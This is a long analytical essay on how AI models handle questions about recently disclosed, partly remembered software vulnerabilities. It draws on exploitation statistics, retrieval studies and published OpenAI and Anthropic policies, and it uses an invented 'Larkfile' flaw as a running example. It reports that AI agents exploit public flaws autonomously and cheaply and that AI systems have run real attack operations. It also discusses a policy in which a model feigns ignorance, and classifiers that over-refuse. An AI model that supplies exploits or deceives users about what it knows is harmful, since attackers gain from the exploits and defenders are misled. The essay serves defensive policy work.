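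These results mean that a chatbot's explanation of a public flaw adds almost nothing for an attacker with a strong AI agent, since the agent needs little information to start and can fetch the advisory itself. But because so little information is now enough, a strong assistant might also turn a partial description into a working exploit if someone asked. In 2024, a request to fill in the missing half of an exploit would mostly have produced nonsense, but that is no longer a safe assumption.

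An attacker might also take a clear explanation from a strong assistant and give it to a weaker model without safeguards that couldn't have understood the original sources. None of these tests measured how much that would help.

### Does an unreliable answer protect anyone?

Anthropic's draft scale lowers a model's uplift score when only some of its many outputs work, because the attacker needs the expertise that the model was supposed to replace to pick out the working ones. By this reasoning, an assistant that fills gaps in a half-remembered exploit gives little uplift, because most of what it adds will be wrong.

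That holds when checking an answer takes skill, but not when a machine can check it. In the experiment by Fang and colleagues, GPT-4 succeeded in 40% of individual attempts but exploited 87% of the flaws at least once in five. If every attempt on every flaw had the same 40% chance, independently of the others, five tries would succeed at least once with probability

$$1 - 0.6^5 \approx 0.92$$

The real figure is a little lower because GPT-4 failed every time on two of the flaws. An attempt cost $3.52 on average and 40% of attempts succeeded, so each success cost $8.80, compared with the researchers' rough estimate of $25 for a human expert. An attacker who can automate the attempts has little reason to care that most of them fail.

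A developer therefore can't treat a model's patchy memory as a safeguard, except perhaps against a beginner who copies invented details by hand.

### What attackers use AI for

Evidence from real attacks, like the experiments, suggests that AI helps attackers more by doing the work than by explaining things. Anthropic analysed accounts it had banned for malicious activity, and Verizon published some of the results in its yearly study of data breaches. *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (jcmunera, 2026) summarises these results. The sample was 793 people who used Claude between March 2025 and February 2026. The typical person asked for help with about 15 different attack techniques, and the median technique already appeared in 55 known pieces of malware. Fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with at most one known example.

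So these attackers mostly wanted help with methods that were already common. They presumably asked because the help saved them time or skill, so the fact that the methods were already public doesn't prove that the help made no difference. From a slightly larger sample of 832 accounts, Anthropic concluded that AI was making attackers more dangerous by helping with the later, more complex stages of an operation. Both samples contain only people Anthropic caught, and it left out the cases it knew too little about.

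Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers more recent operations. In most of them, AI systems carried out or coordinated the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. Anthropic contrasts this with simple question-and-answer use of a chatbot. The report shows where the serious misuse that Anthropic can see is happening, but it can't show that asking a single question is harmless. Its cases aren't a random sample, and someone who asks a chatbot one question about a flaw leaves much less evidence than someone who runs an attack through it.

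The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in November that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) attributes the rise to freely available attack software, which security testers had built for their own use, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The NCSC found that the attacks targeted no new weaknesses and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. The tools worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly, learned from failures immediately and cost little to run. They were also noisy, which makes them easier to detect, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything the NCSC had seen.

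The NCSC nevertheless calls this an uplift in capability. An attacker may gain no new method, yet be able to use an old one against a thousand organisations with the effort of attacking ten. Public flaws can plainly provide uplift if the term includes greater speed and less effort, though not if it means only new methods. Defending an answer on the grounds that "it's nothing new" overlooks these gains, which are what changed this autumn.

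Attacks became easier because software could carry them out by itself. An assistant that adapts an exploit to a list of servers gives that kind of help, but one that tells an administrator what the Larkfile flaw is and why it matters does not, even if the administrator turns out to be an attacker.

### How quickly attacks follow disclosure

How useful an explanation is to an attacker also depends on timing. Repeating public details matters less if most attacks begin before an assistant could repeat them, or long after they are widely known.

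Published figures for how quickly flaws are exploited aren't directly comparable. Google measures the mean time from patch to exploitation, which was 63 days in 2018, minus 1 day in 2024 and an estimated minus 7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A negative number means that attacks began, on average, before there was a patch. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, by Garrity (2026) of VulnCheck, gives a median of 80 days for the first half of 2026, down from 120 in 2025. VulnCheck counts from the publication of the CVE record, and it tracks a different collection of flaws from Google's.

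VulnCheck's data are more useful here because they show the full distribution. *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (VulnCheck, 2026) reports 495 flaws whose first known exploitation was in the first half of 2026, and the full version of the study gives the breakdown.

| Time from CVE publication to first known exploitation | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before publication or within a day | 116 | 23% |
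| 1 to 31 days | 75 | 15% |
| 32 to 365 days | 156 | 32% |
| 1 to 2 years | 56 | 11% |
| 2 to 4 years | 37 | 7% |
| More than 4 years | 55 | 11% |

Attackers who exploit a flaw before it is disclosed already know about it, so an assistant that repeats the advisory doesn't help them. It could still help attackers who start later. When attackers exploited flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint last year, at least two groups started before there was a patch, and three more joined after Microsoft released the patches.

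By some measures, attacks are speeding up. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) describes AI as cutting the time attackers need to exploit known flaws from months to hours. It also finds that 31% of breaches now begin with an exploited flaw, ahead of stolen passwords for the first time. Rapid7 (2026) counted 146 newly disclosed serious flaws with confirmed exploitation in 2025, up from 71 the year before.

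Garrity, on the other hand, found no surge in early attacks. About 200 flaws were exploited within a month of publication in the first half of 2026, much the same as in earlier periods, although the number of published flaws had jumped. Exploited flaws were equal to 1.4% of those published, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that on 3 November officials still hadn't seen a rise in exploitation to match the rise in discoveries. The NCSC reported an increase in AI-assisted attacks three weeks later, so Garrity's figures, which end in June, may already be out of date.

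If an assistant treated every recent flaw as dangerous to discuss, nearly all the flaws it was cautious about would be ones that attackers never use. It usually couldn't tell in advance which ones attackers would use.

### Which questions carry uplift

The evidence suggests that how much an answer helps an attacker depends mainly on whether the assistant does work the attacker would otherwise have to do, and to a lesser extent on how much others have already published. The table uses these two factors to rate the questions people ask about a public flaw. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence above, not measurements.

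| Question | In the first days | Once analyses and exploits are public |
|---|---|---|
| What is it? | Very little | None |
| Am I affected? | Very little | None |
| How do I fix it? | Very little | None |
| How do I detect an attack? | Little, though it shows attackers what defenders watch for | Very little |
| How does the attack work in outline? | Some, if the assistant goes beyond what others have published | Very little |
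| Write me an exploit | Large | Small for a standard copy, larger for one adapted to new targets |

Recency changes the ratings most for the last two questions. An exploit written in the first days after disclosure may be the only public one, while another standard exploit adds little once others have published theirs. For an outline, the rating also depends on how much the assistant adds to what is already public. In the first days, an assistant with web search might find an advisory and a patch but no technical analysis. It could explain the advisory in general terms without giving attackers a head start, but it would give them one if it studied the patch and explained how to attack older versions.

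An assistant that works only from memory will seldom be in that position. Larkfile's vendor disclosed the flaw six weeks before the training cutoff. If the developer released the model four months after the cutoff, the flaw had been public for more than five months when the first user asked about it. Verizon's analysts found that the chance of renewed attacks on a flaw roughly halves after 30 days, again after 90 days, and again after about nine months. By that pattern, the chance for a flaw like Larkfile's would have fallen to about a quarter of its initial level.

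Repeating public information can still help attackers. Almost a third of the flaws in VulnCheck's count had their first known exploitation between one month and one year after publication, when many systems are usually still vulnerable. According to jcmunera, organisations completely fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, and the median time to a complete fix was 43 days.

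An assistant usually remembers less than is public, so it will tend to overestimate how much an explanation of the Larkfile flaw would reveal. It has to be more careful about supplying an exploit. Some flaws are public for years before anybody publishes working code for them, and an assistant that wrote the code during that time would be the first to supply it, however old the advisory was.

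## Looking the flaw up instead of relying on memory

An assistant that can search the web doesn't have to depend on what it half remembers. In the Larkfile case, it can open the vendor's advisory, which lists 4.3 as the fixed version and describes the workaround. Looking a fact up while answering, called retrieval, makes the answer depend less on the training data and more on whether the assistant searches, finds the right page and reads it correctly.

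A careful lookup goes roughly like this:

1. Notice that the question is about a particular flaw, and that the facts may have changed since the training cutoff.
2. Search for both the CVE identifier and the product's name. The identifier is more exact, but users mistype it, and the name will expose the mismatch.
3. Open the vendor's advisory and prefer it to news stories and catalogue entries, which mostly repeat what the vendor said at some earlier point.
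4. Compare the dates of the pages, in case the vendor has revised the advisory since others quoted it.
5. Link to the page and give its date.
6. Say what the search didn't find, such as a workaround or any report of attacks.

Comparing dates matters because entries change often. *Tug-of-War within A Decade* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 30,000 entries changed, out of just over 200,000 flaws from the past decade.

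### Whether the assistant searches at all

In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) gave five commercial models 200 questions about common knowledge and 200 about news from two days in November 2025, which they believed came after the models' training cutoffs. Each model could choose whether to use its vendor's search tool. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched for over 90% of the news questions and only 1% of the others, and got 83% of the news questions right. Mistral Small searched for 20% of the news questions. It correctly answered 38 of the 39 it looked up, but replied that it lacked the information for 90 of the 152 it didn't look up.

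The comparison isn't entirely fair to Mistral Small, which was told to search only for current or obscure facts. GPT-5 mini didn't receive that instruction because of a programming error. Grok 4 Fast did receive it and still searched. All of these models are small or older, so the percentages are a poor guide to the leading assistants of December 2026.

Over half of the news questions contained a hint about time, such as a year or the word "recent", which may have prompted the models to search. On the questions without such a hint, GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast fell from about 0.84 to 0.58 on a score that rewards searching and answering correctly and penalises failing to search. A CVE identifier might work as a hint because it contains a year, but a description like "the Larkfile login flaw" doesn't. Nobody seems to have tested this on vulnerabilities.

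The test also left out half-remembered facts, which are probably the hardest case. A model that recognises Larkfile may not search. It is safer for an assistant to search whenever someone asks about a specific flaw's versions or fix, however sure the model seems, because searching takes only a few seconds and skipping a needed search can leave a server exposed.

Take the 1,000 administrators running Larkfile 4.2 again, a quarter of whom get false reassurance when the assistant answers confidently from memory. If it searches for 90% of them and finds the right advisory 95% of the time, 145 people still get an answer from memory, and about 36 servers stay exposed. If it searches for only 20%, about 200 do. (The rates are made up, and everyone who learns of the danger patches.)

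### What the retrieved text adds

*ProveRAG* (Fayyazi, Hoyos Trueba and colleagues, 2025) describes an early system, first presented in 2024, that consults sources in the order a human analyst might. It reads the flaw's page in the National Vulnerability Database, then the entry for that type of flaw in a catalogue of common weaknesses, then the pages the database links to. The model summarises the relevant material and writes its answer from the summaries. It then checks the answer against the sources, marks it as accurate, invented or incomplete, and quotes the passages it relied on.

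The researchers tested ProveRAG on 482 critical flaws from 2024, using GPT-4o mini, whose training data ended in 2023.

| What the model had | Accurate on how attackers could use the flaw | Accurate on how to protect a system |
|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 11% | 6% |
| ProveRAG | 95% | 80% |
| ProveRAG with a more structured commercial database | 99% | 97% |

GPT-4o mini graded its own answers, so these figures reflect its own judgement of how well the answers matched the retrieved pages. Much of the protective advice came from the catalogue of weaknesses, which covers types of flaw and so doesn't list the fixed version of a particular product. Such advice could count as accurate but be of little use to a Larkfile administrator. In one example, about a flaw in Canon devices, much of the useful material came from Canon's own site.

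Adding the linked pages lowered the model's accuracy on protective advice from 54% to 47% when it worked from raw chunks of pages. Its accuracy reached 79% when it summarised each page first.

Other work suggests that the hard part is often finding the right record. *Adapting Large Language Models to Emerging Cybersecurity using Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Borah, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) tests a small Llama 3 model on the 466 true-or-false statements that Bhusal and colleagues wrote about flaws from 2024. Without retrieval, the model answered "false" every time, which was right for 59.2% of the statements. Retrieving passages with a similar meaning lowered accuracy to 57.6%. Adding a keyword search raised it to 62.5%, and favouring records with the exact CVE identifier raised it to 72.7%. With text that people had prepared by hand, the model reached 82.8%.

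Searching by meaning works badly here because so many flaws have nearly the same description. Zhou and colleagues ran into the same problem. Their plain retrieval system almost never fetched the passages it needed. A better one, which gave more weight to keywords and kept each flaw's text together, raised the correctness of the answers from 0.28 to 0.83 out of 1. Models that they also trained to prefer updated entries scored 0.83 and 0.88, so most of the gain came from finding the right text. (The paper's summary gives different figures, apparently because it swaps the names of two measures.)

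Even the right record can be easy to misread. In one example from Borah and colleagues, a model had to judge the statement that CVE-2024-5022 affects Firefox for iOS before version 126. The search found the record, the model answered "false", and the researchers counted this as a mistake. But the record names only Focus for iOS, a separate Mozilla browser, so the model was arguably right. *CTIConnect* (2025), a test of ten models on security questions with retrieval, finds that the main difficulty is locating the evidence on some tasks and using it on others.

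### When the page is about a different flaw

A model that trusts a retrieved page over its own memory can correct a half-remembered version number, but is misled if the page is about another flaw. Fayyazi, Zuzak and Yang studied this in *LLM Embedding-based Attribution (LEA)* (2025), using three open models and 500 serious flaws, 50 from each year between 2016 and 2025.

A measure called LEA estimates where each word of an answer came from. A model represents a word as a list of numbers called a vector. If the vectors in the question can combine to produce the word's vector, LEA attributes the word to the question. If that works only when the vectors from the retrieved text are added, LEA attributes the word to that text. Otherwise, it attributes the word to the model's own knowledge. For one flaw from 2025, LEA attributed 61% of the answer to the retrieved text, 26% to the model's knowledge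 and 13% to the question.

When the researchers supplied a description of a different flaw, the proportions hardly changed. The models mostly based their answers on the wrong text, for both old and new flaws. For CVE-2024-5756, a flaw in a WordPress email plugin, the wrong text led Google's Gemma 3 to describe a different WordPress plugin. With no text, it described a flaw in VMware's server software.

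LEA uses vectors from the model's first layer, which mostly reflect the words they stand for, so it is probably close to counting the words that an answer shares with its source. This can show which text an answer followed, but not whether the answer is true. The test was also hard. The official description of CVE-2024-5756 doesn't include the CVE number, and if the other descriptions don't include theirs, a model could have spotted the mismatch only by remembering the real flaw.

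The mix-up also happens with real search tools. When the researchers looked up identifiers that don't exist, ChatGPT's web search often returned flaws whose identifiers had the same final digits but a different year. An assistant can catch this by checking that the page shows the right identifier and product before using anything else on it.

### When there is nothing to find

An assistant should tell the user when a search turns up no answer, but having a search tool seems to make models less likely to do so. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 1,188 general questions, half of which had no answer. With search, the models correctly answered 68.8% of the answerable questions, up from 55.5% without it, but declined to answer 47.7% of the unanswerable ones, down from 54.7%.

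Models declined to answer 89 to 99% of the time when the retrieved pages only indicated that no answer existed, but 16 to 20% of the time when the pages merely seemed to support one. Pages indicating that no answer exists are rare because people seldom write about what nobody knows.

Vulnerability catalogues are an exception because they can give a model evidence that helps it decline to answer. For example, the CVE List marks a number as RESERVED or REJECTED, while a general web search for the same number might return only pages about similar flaws. Instructions also help. Xie and colleagues told models that declining was acceptable, showed them examples, and had them first judge whether a question had an answer. On average, these methods raised the rate of declining by 11.5 percentage points and lowered the rate of correct answers by less than two points.

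### What searching doesn't fix

The National Vulnerability Database now gives priority only to flaws that are known to be exploited, or that are in software the US government uses or an executive order defines as critical, The Hacker News reports. It may therefore have little on a flaw in a niche file-transfer server. When a record changes after NIST staff have added details, NIST now re-analyses it only if it knows that the change materially affects those details, so the page may still list the old affected versions after the vendor has corrected them.

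Sources can also disagree. Han, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared four catalogues, two in English, one in Japanese and one in Chinese, in *Domain-constrained Synthesis of Inconsistent Key Aspects in Textual Vulnerability Descriptions*. The descriptions differed in 36 to 67% of cases, depending on the aspect of the flaw being compared. Han and colleagues regard most of these differences as extra detail rather than contradiction. Individual catalogues left out the cause of the flaw in 49 to 66% of entries, and merging all four cut this to 23%, so a second source is often worth reading. But if two sources disagree about whether version 4.2 is vulnerable, the assistant should report the disagreement and treat the server as vulnerable until the vendor's advisory settles it.

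Some pages are false from the start. An assistant searching for a React2Shell test on the first day would have found fake ones, and the invented SQLite flaw CVE-2026-51302 had a critical rating in the national database. Zhou and colleagues warn that people can also manipulate search rankings. Agreement between pages is weak evidence because many are copied from one another. Checking whether the vendor has acknowledged the flaw helps more, although a slow vendor's silence doesn't prove that the flaw is fictitious.

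Some assistants can't search at all, because a company has blocked web access or a developer has left the tool out. When Pathirage and Srijomkwan took the search tools away, the models declined to answer 43 to 77% of the news questions. Of the questions they did answer, they got 21 to 31% wrong, even though the right answer was one of the four choices given. If an assistant can't search, the user can paste in the advisory for it to work from. Otherwise, the best it can offer is the combined answer described earlier.

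### Is looking up an exploit different from recalling one?

In the ProveRAG test, a small Llama model refused all 482 requests that asked, among other things, how an attacker could use a flaw. When the requests came with retrieved text, it refused only about 40. This pattern is hard to defend morally, because answers based on retrieved text were likely to be more accurate, and therefore more useful to an attacker, than answers from memory.

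An assistant gives the user the same code whether it looks up an exploit or recalls it, and the recalled text also came from a publication. This is a reason to doubt the argument that an assistant only passes on another person's publication when it looks up an exploit, but supplies the exploit itself when it recalls one.

In practice, looking a flaw up differs from recalling it mostly in ways that call for more care. A recalled exploit may be garbled, and it dates from before the training cutoff. A search can return one published that morning, when few attackers have it. The assistant can also use search results to pick out a working exploit, which is real help to an attacker when many of the published ones are fake, as with React2Shell. But a search shows the assistant what others have already published, which makes it less likely to reveal something new by accident.

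Most defenders only need to know that a working exploit exists, because that makes the update more urgent. The assistant can tell them that it exists and when it appeared without sharing the code. A professional tester may need the code too, but the case for or against providing it doesn't depend on whether the assistant remembered it or looked it up.

### Larkfile, with and without the advisory

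Suppose the administrator running Larkfile 4.2 asks whether the server is at risk, and the assistant finds the advisory. It could answer:

> Yes, 4.2 has a flaw that lets people in without a valid login. The vendor fixed it in 4.3, so I'd update to that version or later. If you can't do that today, I've quoted a workaround below from the linked advisory, which the vendor last revised on 14 May. I found no reports of attacks, but there may be some that aren't public.

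Quoting the workaround word for word is safer than rephrasing it, since a small change to a setting's name could make it useless.

If the search fails, the answer could be:

> I searched for the vendor's advisory but found only pages about an older Larkfile flaw. I remember a more recent one that lets people in without a valid login, but I'm not sure which version fixed it, so I can't tell you that 4.2 is safe. I'd treat the server as vulnerable until you've checked the vendor's security page, which should also list any workaround.

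The pages about the older flaw list 4.1 as the fixed version, and the model's guess for the newer flaw is also 4.1. That guess probably comes from training on pages like these, so the match is no evidence about the newer flaw. The assistant therefore leaves 4.1 out of its answer.

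## What published rules say, and how a rule for this case could read

A developer can write a rule for choices like leaving 4.1 out of the Larkfile answer. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish some of their rules, and several of these apply to half-remembered flaws, though the companies wrote them for other cases.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The October 2025 version gives each instruction a level of authority (OpenAI, 2025). Users and outside developers can't override rules at the two highest levels, root and system. They can override a user-level default, but only explicitly. Hints in the context are enough to override a guideline.

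Under the root-level rule on dangerous information, a model shouldn't give detailed, actionable steps for anything that is illicit or could harm people or property. If the information also has legitimate uses, the model should stick to neutral facts and leave out step-by-step instructions. Telling someone what the Larkfile flaw is or which version fixed it is clearly allowed, as is a general outline of the attack, but writing a working exploit probably isn't.

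Another root-level rule covers text that the user pastes in. The model may translate, summarise or analyse this text, even if it would have refused to write it, because the user already has it. But the model must not "create or infer missing parts" of disallowed content, or use a link or title from the user to fetch such content. The ban on supplying missing parts fits the case of a user who remembers most of a Larkfile exploit and wants the assistant to fill in the rest.

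OpenAI's advice on uncertainty is only a guideline. The model should mention its doubts whenever they would or should affect what the user does, and more explicitly when a mistake could do serious harm. It should use ordinary phrases like "I think" and avoid percentages unless someone asks for them. OpenAI ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst:

1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
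3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

OpenAI doesn't attach numbers to this ranking, but some invented ones show what it implies. Suppose the five outcomes are worth 1, 0.8, 0, −1 and −3 points, and $p$ is the chance that a remembered detail is right. The average scores are then

$$\text{hedged: } 0.8p - (1-p) = 1.8p - 1 \qquad \text{confident: } p - 3(1-p) = 4p - 3$$

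Hedging is better than silence when the probability $p$ that a fact is right is above about 56%, and stating it confidently is better than hedging when $p$ is above about 91%. An assistant that is 98% sure of the product, 80% sure of the class of flaw and 30% sure of the fixed version should state the product plainly, hedge the class of flaw and leave out the version. The ranking therefore supports treating each fact separately, although OpenAI doesn't say so explicitly.

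The ranking doesn't distinguish a false alarm from false reassurance, but the advice to consider the harm of a mistake can correct for this, because it requires the assistant to be more confident before telling someone they are safe.

One of OpenAI's examples, about a common type of hash called MD5, is close to a half-remembered flaw. A model may well recall the hash of "hello" correctly, because it appears in many programming tutorials. If asked for the hash of "gremlin", the model should say that it isn't sure and recommend a tool that can compute it. In OpenAI's example of a bad answer, the model gives the hash of "hello" instead. OpenAI counts this as a violation even with "I believe" in front of the hash. The Larkfile model makes the same kind of mistake when it offers 4.1, the fix for an older and better-known flaw.

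Under a separate user-level rule, the model should leave out a detail it is unsure of if the answer doesn't need it. Bard could have left out the name of the programmer responsible for the curl flaw. But someone who asks "am I affected?" needs to know which version fixed the flaw, so if the assistant isn't sure of the version, it has to say so.

Another provision could make "I don't know" harder to trust. If a straight answer would reveal dangerous information, OpenAI wants the model to answer as if it didn't have that information. In its example, a user seeks confirmation that certain chemicals make a weapon, and the approved reply is that the model isn't aware of any such use. OpenAI calls this a lie of omission and accepts it because a refusal would confirm the user's guess. It expects such cases to be extremely rare. But if a model did the same with software flaws, a defender who received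 the answer "I don't know how this attack works" couldn't tell whether the model lacked the information or was withholding it.

### What changed in October 2026

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, introduced a new version organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty and transparency include being truthful about what the model knows and is uncertain about. Care includes doing work that people can rely on, so inventing a workaround violates both values.

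Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of OpenAI's rules are still defaults that users and developers can change. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the rulebook.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and finds them similar in philosophy and in practice, with the same red lines and essentially the same order of authority. The 2025 provisions are therefore probably still a good guide to how OpenAI wants its models to handle vulnerabilities they only partly remember.

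One change affects how OpenAI classifies invented details. The old version listed "execution errors", such as giving the wrong dose of a medicine, separately from "misaligned goals". The new one puts both under failures that originate with the model. Mowshowitz would have kept them separate, and one reason to do so is that they may need different fixes. A model that misremembers the version number affected by a flaw needs to look it up, which wouldn't help a model that is pursuing the wrong goal.

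Mowshowitz's main new criticism is that in many of the added examples, several considerations all support the same reply, so neither the model nor a human reader learns what to do when they conflict. This is a fault by OpenAI's own standard, since its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes the examples as often using a hard prompt near an important decision boundary.

A Larkfile example could have the same fault. If a user says they plan to steal a competitor's files and asks for an exploit, both the stated intent and the request call for a refusal. A more useful example would have an administrator running version 4.2 ask whether the server is safe, when the model has only an uncertain memory that version 4.1 fixed the vulnerability. Helpfulness favours giving an answer, but honesty and the risk of harm count against a simple yes.

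### What Anthropic's filters block

Anthropic's most relevant published rules are for classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests to Claude Fable 5 and block dangerous ones. Anthropic sorts security requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, evading security software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Exploit development, penetration testing | Block until Anthropic can better limit access |
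| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Questions about historical vulnerabilities, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow |

The prohibited category includes some techniques that defenders use regularly, because Anthropic considers them much more valuable to attackers. Penetration testing, in which a company hires people to attack its own systems, is in the high-risk category because it imitates an attack.

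The classifiers also have a "safety margin", meaning they block some requests that Anthropic would prefer to allow so that fewer dangerous ones get through. A request has to look very clearly safe to pass. Anthropic made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models, which means more false refusals.

Most Larkfile questions belong in the benign category, which also covers high-level descriptions of attacks. But Anthropic doesn't define "historical". A flaw from 2021 clearly counts as historical, while one patched yesterday might not. Questions about installing the new patch would still be benign, but questions about how the attack works could fall within the safety margin.

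The four categories also sort requests by how dangerous they are, so they don't address whether an answer is accurate. If Fable 5 told the administrator that 4.1 had fixed the Larkfile flaw, the exchange would count as benign and the answer would go through.

None of these OpenAI or Anthropic provisions specifically addresses a flaw that is both recent and partly remembered. Together they cover much of the case, since Anthropic's categories show what an assistant may discuss and OpenAI's guidance shows how certain it should sound. The biggest gap is that neither company singles out false reassurance about a vulnerability as a mistake that takes extra care to avoid.

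### Access for verified defenders

According to Anthropic, legitimate exploit development differs from the harmful kind in who does the work and with what authorisation. An assistant can't check either from a conversation, so both companies have begun to vet people and organisations outside the conversation.

The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* describes OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, as the only way to get GPT-5.6-Cyber, released in August. OpenAI trained this model to find unknown flaws, combine exploits into longer attacks, and refuse fewer of the riskier dual-use requests. Three days before the release, the company had delayed another model, Astra, over its hacking ability. The Next Web notes that the framework behind both decisions covers models' capabilities, not who can use them, so a lot depends on how users are vetted. OECD's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber,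 Raising Dual-Use AI Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards, raises the concern that people could misuse the model.

Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. It plans to keep blocking high-risk requests to Fable 5, which anyone can use, until it can better limit such requests to "known good actors". A tester at a small firm may therefore have a client's permission but no access to a model that will help.

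These vetting programmes matter only for requests like "write me an exploit". Nobody should need vetting to ask which version fixed a flaw. Vetting also doesn't improve a model's memory, so a verified tester who asks for an exploit the model only half remembers can still get one with invented parts.

### Five policies compared

For the ordinary questions, a developer could have the assistant refuse, answer without caveats, answer with a general warning, say how confident it is in each fact and point to the advisory, or look up the flaw before answering. The table applies each policy to the 1,000 administrators who run Larkfile 4.2.

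As before, the assistant would falsely reassure 250 of them if it answered from memory, and everyone who learns of the danger installs the patch. If the assistant leaves the question open, 60% look up the advisory. If it gives a general warning, such as "AI can make mistakes", 20% do. These numbers are invented.

| Policy | Servers left exposed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 400 | People who don't look elsewhere learn nothing |
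| Answer flatly | 250 | Wrong details sound as certain as right ones |
| Add a general warning | 200 | The warning doesn't show which detail is doubtful |
| Answer fact by fact, with a pointer | 100 | The assistant may misjudge its own memory |
| Look up first, then answer fact by fact if that fails | About 15 | Some assistants can't search, and a search can find the wrong page |

The last figure is based on the better search rates from the previous section, where about 36 people received false reassurance from the assistant's memory. Here the assistant withholds that reassurance, and 40% of those 36 people don't check the advisory.

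The ranking of the policies is more reliable than the exact figures. A general warning would do as well as the fact-by-fact answer only if it made 60% of people check. That seems unlikely for a sentence that appears under every answer, including those with nothing doubtful in them.

Refusing gives attackers nothing. This is a small advantage for ordinary questions, since the answers would barely help attackers anyway, but a larger one for exploits, where the ranking in the table no longer applies. A rule needs a separate provision for exploits because an assistant that looked one up first would be more likely to provide a working one.

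### A draft rule

This draft is this reference's own, and no developer has adopted it.

> When someone asks about a publicly disclosed vulnerability, look it up if you can, starting with the vendor's advisory. If you can't, share what you remember, say which details you're unsure of, and leave out any you would have to guess. Tell the user when your knowledge ends and where to check. Don't tell anyone from memory alone that they are safe or that an update can wait. Don't write or complete an exploit, or work out attack steps that nobody has published, unless your developer has verified that the user is authorised. If you are withholding something, say so rather than pretending you don't know it.

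A developer that ranks instructions by authority, as OpenAI does, could make the parts about accuracy user-level defaults. A novelist could then explicitly ask for a made-up flaw. But if a company's software accepted only a version number, that format alone wouldn't justify a guess, and the model could return "unknown". The part about exploits would suit the system level, where OpenAI can vary a rule by product and user, because a vetting programme needs different rules for different users.

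A written rule would be useful here even for a model that can reason about honesty and harm by itself, for two reasons that OpenAI gave in March. A model rarely knows the user's full situation, so a specific rule makes its answers more predictable. A public rule also lets people tell whether a behaviour is a mistake or intended. For example, an administrator who hears "I can't tell you that 4.2 is safe" could find out that the assistant is meant to answer that way. OpenAI also accepts that rules can't cover everything, and says models will need broader skills such as communicating uncertainty well.

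### The six Larkfile questions

The table shows how the rule would apply to an assistant that has only its memory and to one that has found the vendor's advisory and a published technical analysis.

| Question | From memory | With the published pages |
|---|---|---|
| What is it? | A flaw in the Larkfile file-transfer server that lets people in without a valid login | The same, with the severity and date |
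| Am I affected? | "I'm not sure which version fixed it, so treat 4.2 as vulnerable until you've checked the advisory" | "Yes, the fix came in 4.3" |
| How do I fix it? | "Install the newest version. I don't remember a workaround, but the advisory may have one" | Update to 4.3 or later, with the workaround quoted word for word |
| How do I detect an attack? | General advice for login bypasses, described as general | The traces listed in the analysis |
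| How does the attack work in outline? | What a login bypass is, and that the assistant doesn't remember the cause of this one | A plain summary of the analysis, with nothing added |
| Write me an exploit | A refusal, with an offer to help patch or look for signs of a break-in | The same, plus whether a working exploit is public |

The assistant can sometimes give good advice without the missing fact, as with the question about the fix. "Install the newest version" is right whether the fix came in 4.1 or 4.3, as long as the vendor has released it. The assistant should also send the user to the advisory, because the vendor may maintain several release lines, as CrateDB's does.

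The rule is probably too strict about old, widely published exploits, which a student or tester may have good reason to want. But an assistant that only half remembers the code can't be sure its version matches the published one. An assistant with search could check, so a developer might reasonably allow more in that case.

### Three harder cases

Suppose a user pastes in a CVE identifier and writes, "This is the new Larkfile one, what does it do?" The CVE List marks it only as RESERVED. The assistant remembers a Larkfile login bypass and could easily attach that description to the new number. Under the rule, it would reply that the CVE List gives no details for this number and that it knows of an older Larkfile flaw, which may be unrelated. It would also suggest checking the vendor's security page for an advisory. If the user then asks for a best guess, the assistant should decline.

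A user might claim to be a penetration tester with a client's permission and ask for a Larkfile exploit. OpenAI's October 2025 rules forbid the model to ask about a user's intent in order to decide whether to refuse. This makes sense here because an attacker can give the same answers as a tester. Under the draft rule, the assistant doesn't give the exploit because of the claim alone, but the claim also shouldn't make it more suspicious of the other five questions. The 2024 models that students used in a defence competition seem to have made that mistake.

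The assistant can tell the tester about vetted access programmes, and help check which version the client runs or write up the findings. If the tester pastes in part of an exploit, the assistant can explain in general terms what that part does without supplying the rest. This will frustrate honest testers who can't get into a programme, but otherwise anyone could get an exploit by claiming to be a tester.

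In the third case, Larkfile's vendor released a patch yesterday, and an administrator pastes in the changed code and asks whether the patch is safe to install. Anthropic classes helping with patches as benign, but also warns that attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a patch. The assistant can explain which features the change affects, what to test first and why the update is urgent. It shouldn't work out how to attack an unpatched server.

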